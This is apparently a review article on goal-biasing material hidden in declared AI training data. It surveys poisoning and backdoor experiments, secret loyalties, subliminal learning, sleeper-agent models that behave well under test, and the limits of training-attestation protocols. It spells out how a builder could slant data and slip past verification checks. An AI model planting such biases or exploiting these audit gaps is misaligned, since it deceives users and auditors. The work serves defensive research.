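# Goal-biasing content hidden in openly declared AI training data

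## What it means to declare training data, and what a true declaration leaves open

A declared dataset is the full set of data that a builder says it used to train an AI model. The builder can publish a list of the documents or give it to an inspector. Even a complete and accurate list can openly include goal-biasing content, because the builder chose the documents. Goal-biasing content is training material that shifts what a model tries to bring about, for example towards favouring one company's products or one government's positions.

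Two mostly separate bodies of research bear on declarations of training data. Security researchers have spent about twenty years studying data poisoning, the placing of examples in training data so that the trained model acquires behaviour its users or reviewers did not agree to. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Research on proving which data produced a model is much newer, and most of it assumes that the problem to detect is a false list of training data.

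### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of its connections. Training shows the network examples and, when it gets one wrong, shifts the weights slightly so that it would do better next time. Nobody writes the model's behaviour in as rules. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast this with ordinary software, where a security tool can flag a changed line of code. A bias that came in through the data is spread through the weights and leaves no obvious mark there.

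The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest training stage, the model learns language and general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Later, smaller stages, called fine-tuning, shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and developers reward or penalise them based on human preferences or, in subjects like mathematics, on whether the answer is correct.

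Declarations differ greatly between these stages. A pretraining set can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any team could read. A fine-tuning set can be much smaller; the Safety Report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning data is the hardest to declare, because the model writes the text it learns from during the run. No list drawn up beforehand can contain that text, so a builder would also have to declare the tasks and the scoring rules. A builder may also be able to list only its own share of the training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully transparent language models, cites Locai, which releases all of its fine-tuning data, although the data behind the base model it started from is only partly public.

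AI models write a growing share of later-stage training data. This synthetic data saves a good deal of human labour. One common use is distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A reviewer can read those outputs, but the declared list may not cover the training history of the model that wrote them. Partly for this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want builders to record which model wrote each synthetic sample.

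### Why a reviewer asks for the data

Reviewers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals by inspecting its parameters. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, point out that an auditor can read through software code but not billions of parameters. Questioning the model from outside (a black-box audit) can also fail, because a model can behave well under test and differently in use. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a "sleeper agent" model that did this.

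The dataset is therefore the closest thing to the model that an auditor can read. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) argue that knowing how much data was used, whether it included texts likely to teach a dangerous skill, and whether it included safety training helps an auditor target the rest of the examination. But a builder can lie about its data, and publishing everything does not prove the declaration true. The same code and documents can produce different weights on a second run, so even an outsider who could afford to retrain the model could not check the declaration simply by comparing the results.

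Attestation is evidence that lets an outsider confirm that a stated training run, on stated data, produced a given model. In outline, the builder computes a hash (a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character) for each of the data, the code and the finished weights, then combines the hashes in a record that nobody can forge afterwards. Aguirre and Millet built a version of this for fine-tuning, using a security chip that most servers already contain. Purely cryptographic proofs of training are still prototypes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rates them as much harder to produce than proofs about running a finished model.

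Even if all of it worked perfectly, a matching fingerprint would show that the model trained on the listed documents, but not why they are there. In Choi and colleagues' formal definition, a Prover (the builder who makes a claim about training data) trains on a dataset D* and reports a dataset D to a Verifier (the outside party who checks the claim). A valid protocol is a set of tests that the Prover passes, with high probability, if and only if D is the same as D*. The definition is meant to catch a builder who hides data because it breaks the Verifier's rules. A builder who hands over D* counts as honest, whatever D* contains.

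Aguirre and Millet include the absence of backdoors among the properties a verifier could attest, but later say under future work that the project "has yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets". The later statement is more accurate, because their record can rule out a backdoor that someone secretly added alongside the declared inputs, but not one contained in those inputs.

### Two builders

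Two hypothetical companies, Northgate and Halden, each sell hospitals an AI assistant that recommends medical supplies. Each also owns a firm that makes some of those supplies.

Northgate trains its assistant on a million documents plus a thousand internal memos praising its own gloves and syringes, but declares only the million documents. Halden declares all its training data, including 10,000 genuine product reviews. Its staff picked these from a pool of 200,000, and they are somewhat more favorable to Halden's products than the pool as a whole. Both assistants recommend their owners' products a little too often.

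Northgate's declaration is false, and a sensitive enough attestation scheme would expose it, because training on the declared million documents would not produce those weights. Halden's declaration is true, so it will pass every check of that kind, however good the cryptography gets. A reviewer can read all 10,000 reviews and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the slant exists only in comparison with the 190,000 that Halden left out, and the declaration doesn't list those. To find the slant, somebody has to examine the content, the finished model, or how the staff made their selection.

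### How a bias can hide in data that anyone may read

Public research has concentrated on four forms of concealment. The trigger is the oldest of these in machine learning. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present in the input. NIST traces the idea to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images, changed their labels, and got a classifier that misclassified any image with the patch. In a language model, the cue can be a phrase or a context, such as signs that the user works for a government. In simple versions, the cue appears in the training data as ordinary text.

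Examples can also be harmless individually but bias a model through what they have in common. Halden's reviews are a mild case. Banerjee and Aarne point to more striking experiments, in which a model inferred both a cue and the behaviour attached to it from data that contained neither.

A model that writes training data can pass its biases on to the models trained on it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) studies how a bias that contractors plant in a teacher model's training data passes to its student models. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on an online forum, describes an experiment in which warmth towards one country passed to a student model even though the researchers had filtered out every overt reference to that country.

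In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through generated data that never mentions the trait. In one demonstration, a teacher model that favoured owls generated only number sequences, and a student model trained on them came to favour owls too, provided that both models derived from the same base. A human reviewer reading those sequences would find no sign of the preference.

Content that enters by these routes can be crude or elaborate. The forum essay distinguishes an ordinary backdoor, where the attacker fixes both the cue and the response in advance, from a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately instilled, to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal. A secretly loyal model has to work out in each case what would help the principal and whether acting is worth the risk, so there may be no fixed cue to search for. *AIs with Secret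 Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, contrasts these loyalties with those a builder documents openly, which are at least exposed to market pressure and public scrutiny. Simple secret loyalties already exist in laboratory models, such as those behind *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

Banerjee and Aarne think a steady political slant is the least worrying of these possibilities, because it shows up once someone asks the model enough political questions, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until its cue appears. By that reasoning, a reviewer could also find Halden's bias by testing the assistant, though not by reading the list, but only if they thought to ask about gloves.

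### The builder is not the attacker most studies assume

In most poisoning research, the attacker is an outsider. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) can post on the web but has no access to the training code, data or weights, and cannot control which pages a developer collects. Souly and colleagues start from the same concern in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), that pretraining data comes from a public web which adversaries can easily manipulate. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray". The contractors in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* have slightly more access. They can add examples to a fine-tuning set once, but control nothing else.

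*Can Open Be Too Open?* distinguishes two further adversaries from these. A malicious insider has access to parts of the pipeline but must get past the employer's code reviews, data audits and pre-release tests. A malicious developer doesn't face these checks, because it is the organisation that would run them, and it fully controls the data, the pipeline and the released weights. Banerjee and Aarne place executives between the two. An executive can often override security controls and may influence the internal review.

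A builder therefore has powers that an outsider lacks. It chooses the documents and, unless the attestation scheme removes that choice, as the one Choi and colleagues propose does, their order. It also decides what training comes afterwards, and it can inspect the result and start again. An outsider gets one attempt and may never learn whether it worked. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) treats the trainer as the adversary and proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple models no efficient test can find a backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data.

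A builder who declares its training data has one disadvantage compared with an outsider who poisons web pages: it must show the material to a reviewer who may be looking for exactly that, while the outsider never has to draw anyone's attention to the pages. Experimental results on how few documents are enough also matter to them for different reasons. The outsider may be able to place only a few documents, whereas the builder can place as many as it likes and benefits from needing only a few because a reviewer who samples the dataset is likely to miss them.

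### Why intent is hard to establish

Every dataset reflects choices, most of them innocent. According to the Safety Report, developers usually filter data to remove duplicates and harmful text, protect copyright and privacy, take out dangerous knowledge, and cover more topics and sources. Each choice changes what the model learns from. If Halden's staff had dropped all reviews under fifty words, and this happened to favor the company's own products, the declared dataset could be identical to one they had slanted on purpose.

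In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) conclude that nobody can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about what normal data, or the attack, looks like. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and left the labels alone. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else, yet the doctored pictures were plausible enough, since hats sometimes appear in the collection anyway. They also found that, with an untampered ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a photograph could push a model into answering "tennis ball". As data, the planted hat and the naturally occurring ball are the same sort of thing, a feature that predicts a label.

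They then propose an assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and build a detector that works well in a range of standard cases where the assumption holds. This only helps someone reviewing Halden a little, because a builder who wants a slight lean need not plant anything strong. The impossibility result, for its part, covers only what the data alone can show. A reviewer who also had the original pool of 200,000 reviews, or the instructions Halden gave its staff, would be much better placed, but a declared dataset includes neither.

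Calling training data slanted requires a baseline for comparison. Banerjee and Aarne, who want the US government to test models for political bias, concede that any judgement of what counts as neutral is partly subjective. The same problem arises with reviews of medical gloves, though they are less contentious than politics. Halden can say that it kept the most detailed reviews, and a reviewer who suspects otherwise has to show what a fair selection of 10,000 would have looked like.

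## Protocols that prove which data trained a model

Anyone judging whether Halden picked its 10,000 reviews fairly first has to know that the assistant was trained on those reviews. Choi and colleagues call a procedure that establishes this a proof-of-training-data. Theirs combines several checks, each meant to catch a different kind of lie. They present it as an initial proposal. It defeats the published attacks on earlier schemes of this kind, but they have no proof that it would defeat every attack.

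### What the Prover has to show

The formal definition requires the Verifier to accept the true dataset D* with probability at least 1 − δ₁. The Verifier must also reject any other dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, even if the Prover supports it with any forged evidence it can feasibly compute. Both δs must be far below one half, but they can't be zero, partly because hardware noise makes it impossible to repeat a training run exactly.

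In the preprint, Choi and colleagues distinguish two ways the Prover can cheat. It can invent a record of training that never happened, or it can search for a different dataset that would actually produce the same weights. The crudest form of the second is to claim that training started from the final weights and took no steps.

The Prover's evidence consists of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during a long training run. The checkpoints, dataset, code and settings together make up the training transcript. The documents used between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment.

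The protocol has to use far less computing power than training. A Verifier could rerun the whole transcript, but a government that did this for every AI developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Choi and colleagues accept from the outset that such a limited check is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few documents.

### The memorization test

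The main test uses an effect that, as far as Choi and colleagues know, nobody had documented before. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this with the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[L(d', W)] - L(d, W)$$

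Here L is the loss and D_v is a set of documents that the Prover held out of training, so the first term is the average loss on unseen text. If that average is 3.2 and the loss on a web page is 3.1, the page scores 0.1.

In a true transcript, the scores of a segment's documents jump at the checkpoint saved right after that segment and then fade. A checkpoint the Prover faked by blending two real ones shows no such jump.

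The jump also helps to estimate how much of the declared data the Prover skipped. The Verifier ranks the held-out documents by how much their scores changed at a checkpoint and marks off the bottom slice, say the lowest tenth. Few documents that the model really trained on should fall that low. The test divides one share by the other:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of the segment's declared documents below the mark}}{\text{share of held-out documents below the mark}}$$

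If 1% of the documents in a segment the Prover trained on in full fall below the mark, against 10% of held-out documents, then λ is 0.1. If the Prover had skipped half the segment, about 10% of the skipped half would fall below the mark, as with held-out text. That would bring the figure for the whole segment to 5.5% and λ to 0.55. In both cases λ is a little above the fraction skipped (0 and 0.5). Because λ is an upper bound on that fraction, a low value lets the Verifier clear a segment with little computation. The true fraction may be smaller than λ, so a high value is only a reason to look closer.

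### A data order that nobody can choose

To find a second dataset that leads to the same weights, a forger needs some freedom. It could pick a convenient starting point, or tune each document to the weights the model will have when it reaches that document. Choi and colleagues remove both options by deriving the run's random seed from the data:

$$s = H(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{rand})$$

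H is a hash function and ∘ joins strings end to end. The last item is a 32-bit number that the Prover picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then use the seed s to set the starting weights, the order of the documents and the choice of held-out set. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore all three, so the forger can no longer know what weights the model will have when it trains on a given document.

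The Verifier recomputes the seed from the dataset and then checks statistically whether the Prover followed the resulting order. If the Prover did, clearly more than half of a segment's documents should show a bigger jump in memorization than the dataset's median document, compared with about half under an unrelated order.

### Retraining the suspicious parts

Segments that fail a test go on a list for retraining. The Verifier adds a few segments at random, in case the Prover slipped extra data into every segment and so shifted the baseline for all of them. For each one, it starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared documents, and compares its own result Ŵ with the reported checkpoint. The two should agree to within a tolerance ε, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

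$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \varepsilon$$

This is the strongest test in the protocol and the most expensive, which is why the cheaper ones come first.

### What the tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. With a 1% sample of each segment, the new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the training run, not counting retraining. Each sampled document requires about four loss calculations, and each calculation takes a third as much computing as a training update.

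In simulations where the Prover secretly skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the documents in a segment, λ consistently distinguished these segments from honest ones. Detecting removed data matters if a builder claims to have included safety training that it left out.

Added data was harder to detect. The memorization test failed because the Verifier can't score documents it has never seen. When the team added 50% more web text to a single segment, the memorization results looked normal, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments. Adding 5% more data of a different kind, computer code from GitHub, had the same effect. Retraining then confirmed that something was wrong.

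But 5% of one segment is about 25 million tokens, and goal-biasing material could be far smaller. Souly and colleagues installed backdoors with 250 documents. Choi and colleagues say that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and they list inserted backdoors among the things the protocol cannot yet detect. Northgate's thousand undeclared memos, a tenth of a percent of its training data, would probably go undetected.

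They also say the protocol might miss a small direct edit to the weights, or a large change that the Prover disguises by briefly lowering the learning rate. The memorization effect weakens near the end of training, though it was still clear there in the largest model they examined, which had a billion parameters. The protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning or other training where the data is not known in advance, because the seed has to come from the data before training on it starts. The Prover also has to let the Verifier see its data, weights and code.

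An appendix to the paper lists what different Verifiers might want to find out, including whether a model has a backdoor. Success on that entry means a test that "allows reliable detection of backdoors through code or data audits", but the paper offers no such audit. Even a perfect version of its protocol would only give the auditor the documents the model was trained on, and the auditor would still have to work out what the model learned from them.

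### Order and randomness also shape the model

A list of documents is also an incomplete account of training. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone who controls only the order of the data can change what a model learns. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on where the previous ones left the weights. In the paper's formula for the total change over one pass through the data, the largest term is the same in any order, but an adversary can exploit a smaller term, proportional to the square of the learning rate, that depends on the order of the batches.

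Experiments on small image and text classifiers tested the effect of reordering training data, using only genuine, unaltered examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, changing the order of the batches cut test accuracy from about 91% to between 78% and 80%. Changing the batch order barely affected a news article classifier, but moving articles between batches cut its accuracy by up to 34 percentage points.

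They also installed backdoors in an image classifier by controlling which genuine pictures it trained on and in what order. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker had access to the model, and 68% without access. The usual method, which uses doctored pictures, reached 99%.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models with billions of parameters. Still, it is a good reason to include the data order in any declaration and to keep the builder from choosing it, as the hashed seed does.

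Random numbers are a subtler vulnerability. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few details almost imperceptibly. They proved two main results about when the bank could detect this.

If secure digital signatures are possible, a firm can add a hidden signature check to any classifier it supplies to a bank. If the bank can only test the classifier from outside, no efficient procedure will find an input on which the altered version behaves differently from the original. The firm adds the check by changing the model itself, so an honest transcript of training would not lead to the altered weights.

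The other result is more relevant to declared data. It covers a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, with only the final layer learned from data. The firm runs the agreed algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. No efficient test can find the resulting backdoor, even with access to the weights and the data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of modern cryptography. A similar proof for another simple network assumes that a different statistical problem is hard.

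Even a flawless proof that a model came from the declared data and code would not rule out this backdoor unless it also certified the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the Verifier supply the random numbers, that the builder prove it drew them honestly, or that several independent servers generate them together. The hashed seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol is a measure of this sort, since it fixes the starting weights through a public generator.

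The theorem applies narrowly. Ordinary neural networks start from random weights and change all of them during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden structure would survive that. They prove nothing about language models. They also don't prove that poisoned data can be undetectable, and they think existing statistical defences make this unlikely. They point out that certified training helps only when the outside firm supplies only computing power. If the firm also supplies expertise, the problem is "considerably harder". Halden chooses its own data and methods, so the harder problem applies to it.

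### Why poisoned data cannot hide like a cipher

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that one common kind of data poisoning cannot achieve the same secrecy. In this kind, the attacker installs a backdoor by labelling examples so that inputs satisfying a secret rule get the bad response and the rest get a normal one. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too complex for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

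Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a simple secret rule, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For a rule designed to be hard to learn, both sides scored about 50%, no better than chance.

The theorem is promising for a reviewer, but it assumes that the defender starts with examples already sorted into those that set off the backdoor and those that don't. Kaneko says that obtaining them may be the hard part. A reviewer who holds a declared dataset has the attacker's examples, but nobody has marked them. The theorem also covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. Finally, it assumes a yes-or-no rule, and a slight bias towards one company's gloves may not have one.

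### Signed records and zero-knowledge proofs

Later work has mostly tried to detect undeclared training data or to let the builder keep its data private. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses a weakness that Choi and colleagues reported, which is that a model can have memorized every declared document to the expected degree and still have trained on others.

The system writes a signed record of every training step, containing fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights before and after the update. It replays some steps at random to check that the declared update rule turns the earlier weights into the later ones. The more steps a builder falsifies, the more likely the system is to replay one. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 1.19 times slower in the reference run at the largest size. Anyone can later ask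 whether a particular text was in the training data. The fast version depends on the builder being unable to tamper with a disguised program that runs on the builder's machines.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for such trust by proving cryptographically that a computation produced the claimed result, while revealing nothing else about the inputs. In principle, a builder could use one to prove that it ran a stated algorithm on a fixed dataset without revealing any of the documents.

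The difficulty is how long the proofs take to compute. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, even if each step took no longer to prove. The protocol in Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, takes about 3 seconds per step, but for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks. It also checks whether each training record belongs to a set that a bank has authorised, but it does not yet ensure that its two fingerprints of the data describe the same records.

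Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof to avoid the computation it would require. The builder commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the builder proves how those weights score on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The proof doesn't show what data the builder used. But an auditor who already suspected Halden of favouring its own gloves might find it more useful than a proof about the dataset, because the company could not adjust the model after seeing the test texts.

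*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that links a model's answer to an authority-approved dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. Its usefulness for detecting bias depends entirely on how carefully the authority inspected the dataset.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan. Before training, the builder would publish fingerprints of its dataset, starting weights and model design. During training, it would publish fingerprints of intermediate results, while a device controlled by the auditor would record the traffic between machines. The auditor could then pick any step and demand a proof that the fingerprints and the recorded traffic are consistent with each other.

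They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of a very large training run, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. The design is so far a blueprint, and it does not cover reinforcement learning or models that route each token through only some of their parts, as many leading models do. It also needs a zero-knowledge proof of the step that computes weight updates, in the arithmetic that AI chips use. They say nobody has yet produced such a proof for a full language model, and they call this the riskiest item on their list.

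### Attestation by hardware

Hardware-based verification is faster but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chip signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and an outsider can check that signature before trusting the results.

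Older sealed areas covered only a computer's main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) works around this on older equipment by sending the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary graphics chip and recomputing a random part of it inside the sealed area. Newer graphics chips have their own sealed areas, and *PAL*M* (2026) notes that training itself can run inside them.

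A signature on the software gives no information about the data unless the software also records what it reads. Aguirre and Millet's prototype does this, but when they published it in 2024, no third party had audited it, and it ran only on one company's cloud service with publicly available data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to hardware schemes in general because a few firms control the chips, which they argue makes such schemes a poor basis for agreements between rival states.

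Schemes that cover training data or finished models differ in what they link together, and few check the documents' contents.

| Scheme | What it ties together | What it checks about content |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Dataset, its order, starting weights, checkpoints | Nothing, but the Verifier receives the data and can read it |
| Liu and Sharma | Each batch of data, the weights before and after it, the update rule | Whether a text that the Verifier already has was in the data |
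| Sharma | Training records, each training step, an authorised set of records | Whether each record is in the authorised set |
| Liang and colleagues | Finished weights and their score on the auditor's texts | Nothing; it tests the model |
| *ZKPROV* | A model's answer and an approved dataset | Nothing beyond the authority's approval |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Dataset, starting weights, model design, intermediate results, network traffic | Optionally, how many sampled documents a public classifier flags |
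| Aguirre and Millet | Code, data hash, computing used, finished weights | Nothing |

Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, the reviewer holds the documents. With a zero-knowledge proof, the builder doesn't have to hand them over, so any check of their content has to be part of the proof. Of the protocols in the table, only Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' provides for such a check with a classifier. The builder would promise in advance that no more than a stated share of its data would trip a public filter, and would then prove it on a random sample. That could work for material that a filter can recognise one document at a time, such as instructions for making weapons. It would not catch Halden's slant, which no single review shows.

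## Backdoor experiments: how many documents were enough, and whether the behaviour lasted

The more goal-biasing documents a builder needs, the more likely a filter or a human reader is to catch them. Most of what researchers know about how many are needed comes from backdoors, which are convenient to study because the behaviour either appears on its cue or doesn't. Most of these experiments assume an outside attacker, so some of their figures need checking before anyone applies them to a builder like Halden.

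### Measuring the dose as a share

Until late 2025, studies of pretraining usually reported the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1%. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, both on clean data.

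The researchers tested four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request when it saw a cue. For the fourth, which had no cue, the researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts and trained the models to favour one side of each pair, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or the wrong answer about which of two rivers is longer.

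Three of the four behaviours outlasted the clean stages. Some models still produced gibberish on every test prompt that contained the cue, and wrote as well as clean models without it. Under a hand-written attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their instructions than clean models did. The product preferences and factual errors also persisted, but compliance with harmful requests did not. On those requests, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the cue often made their answers incoherent.

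The product preference is the most like Halden's of these behaviours. It affects every user who asks about the product, and Zhang and colleagues point out that companies have a financial reason to want it. But they tested it only at the full 0.1%, or 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons.

The researchers tested smaller amounts of poisoned data only for the backdoor that made models produce gibberish. A tenth of the original amount worked about as well, and a hundredth (0.001% of the training data) still clearly worked after later training on clean data. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the effect depended on the share of poisoned data or the absolute amount.

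### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the most of a fixed computing budget, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens.

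The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran every combination three times. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a cue. To test this, they had the model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the cue, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the cue raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text is noticeably worse.

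The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the documents' share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to get the same effect on the 13-billion-parameter model as 250 had on the smallest one.

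The behaviour also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each run, however much clean text lay between them. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models start to show it after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model takes about 150 to 250, and with a total of 250 it ends up with the weakest backdoor of the four sizes.

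The two studies agree fairly well when the poisoned data is measured in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the gibberish attack clearly worked at a million tokens, but its effect was unclear at 100,000. Souly and colleagues found the threshold between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the documents differed in length and form, but the earlier percentages seem to result from the size of the dataset.

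Gibberish is among the least demanding behaviours to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense. Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. To favour Halden's gloves convincingly, an assistant would have to notice when gloves are relevant and give an answer that a hospital would believe.

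Anthropic also argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main problem is getting documents into the dataset. This argument applies only to attackers outside the organisation that builds the dataset.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

The same team repeated the comparison with a behaviour that leaves the model coherent, which was switching from English to German on a cue. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from throughout its training, and resumed training from the halfway point with data that taught the switch. Across runs in which the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and less on how the team had arranged them.

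The backdoor was hard to notice because the model responded in English without the cue, and a poisoned version scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

They then tested fine-tuning, the stage at which Halden would probably add its reviews. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a cue was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned ones were enough to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

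The researchers fitted a formula to the fine-tuning results in which the required number of documents grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. This means the number barely increases as the dataset grows. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so this general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact formula.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training setup. With the dataset held at 1,000 examples, changing only the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) varied the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo between 20 and 90. Where the poisoned examples appeared during fine-tuning also mattered, so a declaration should give the training settings along with the data order.

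### Small amounts of slanted data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models learn bad behaviour more readily. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. In each poisoned set, 25 to 100 examples (0.5% to 2%) taught undesirable behaviour.

One of their three datasets represents a case that is unusual in this literature, in which the developer has no bad intentions. A company wants an assistant for editing news articles and asks for balanced training data, but the articles it collects lean to one side on some issues. To simulate this, the team mixed hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality, with passages from books. The other two datasets taught models to comply with harmful requests and to write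 insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

After five passes through the data, the larger models had generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. In the team's regression, a model ten times the size scored about 0.15 higher for harmful compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 higher for political bias. The trend for insecure code was similar but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite trend. The team couldn't tell whether the larger versions were unusually robust or the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

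They also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for political bias after training on sets with no more than 100 biased examples in 5,000.

Bowen and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so their results, like Zhang and colleagues', don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. They also concede that 0.5% may be far more than an outsider could get into a model's training data by posting on the web. Halden, though, would need only 200 reviews to reach 2% of its 10,000. More importantly, unlike Halden's reviews, Bowen and colleagues' biased examples were openly hostile, which any reader would have noticed. None of these experiments measured how much subtly slanted data like Halden's it takes to change a model's behaviour.

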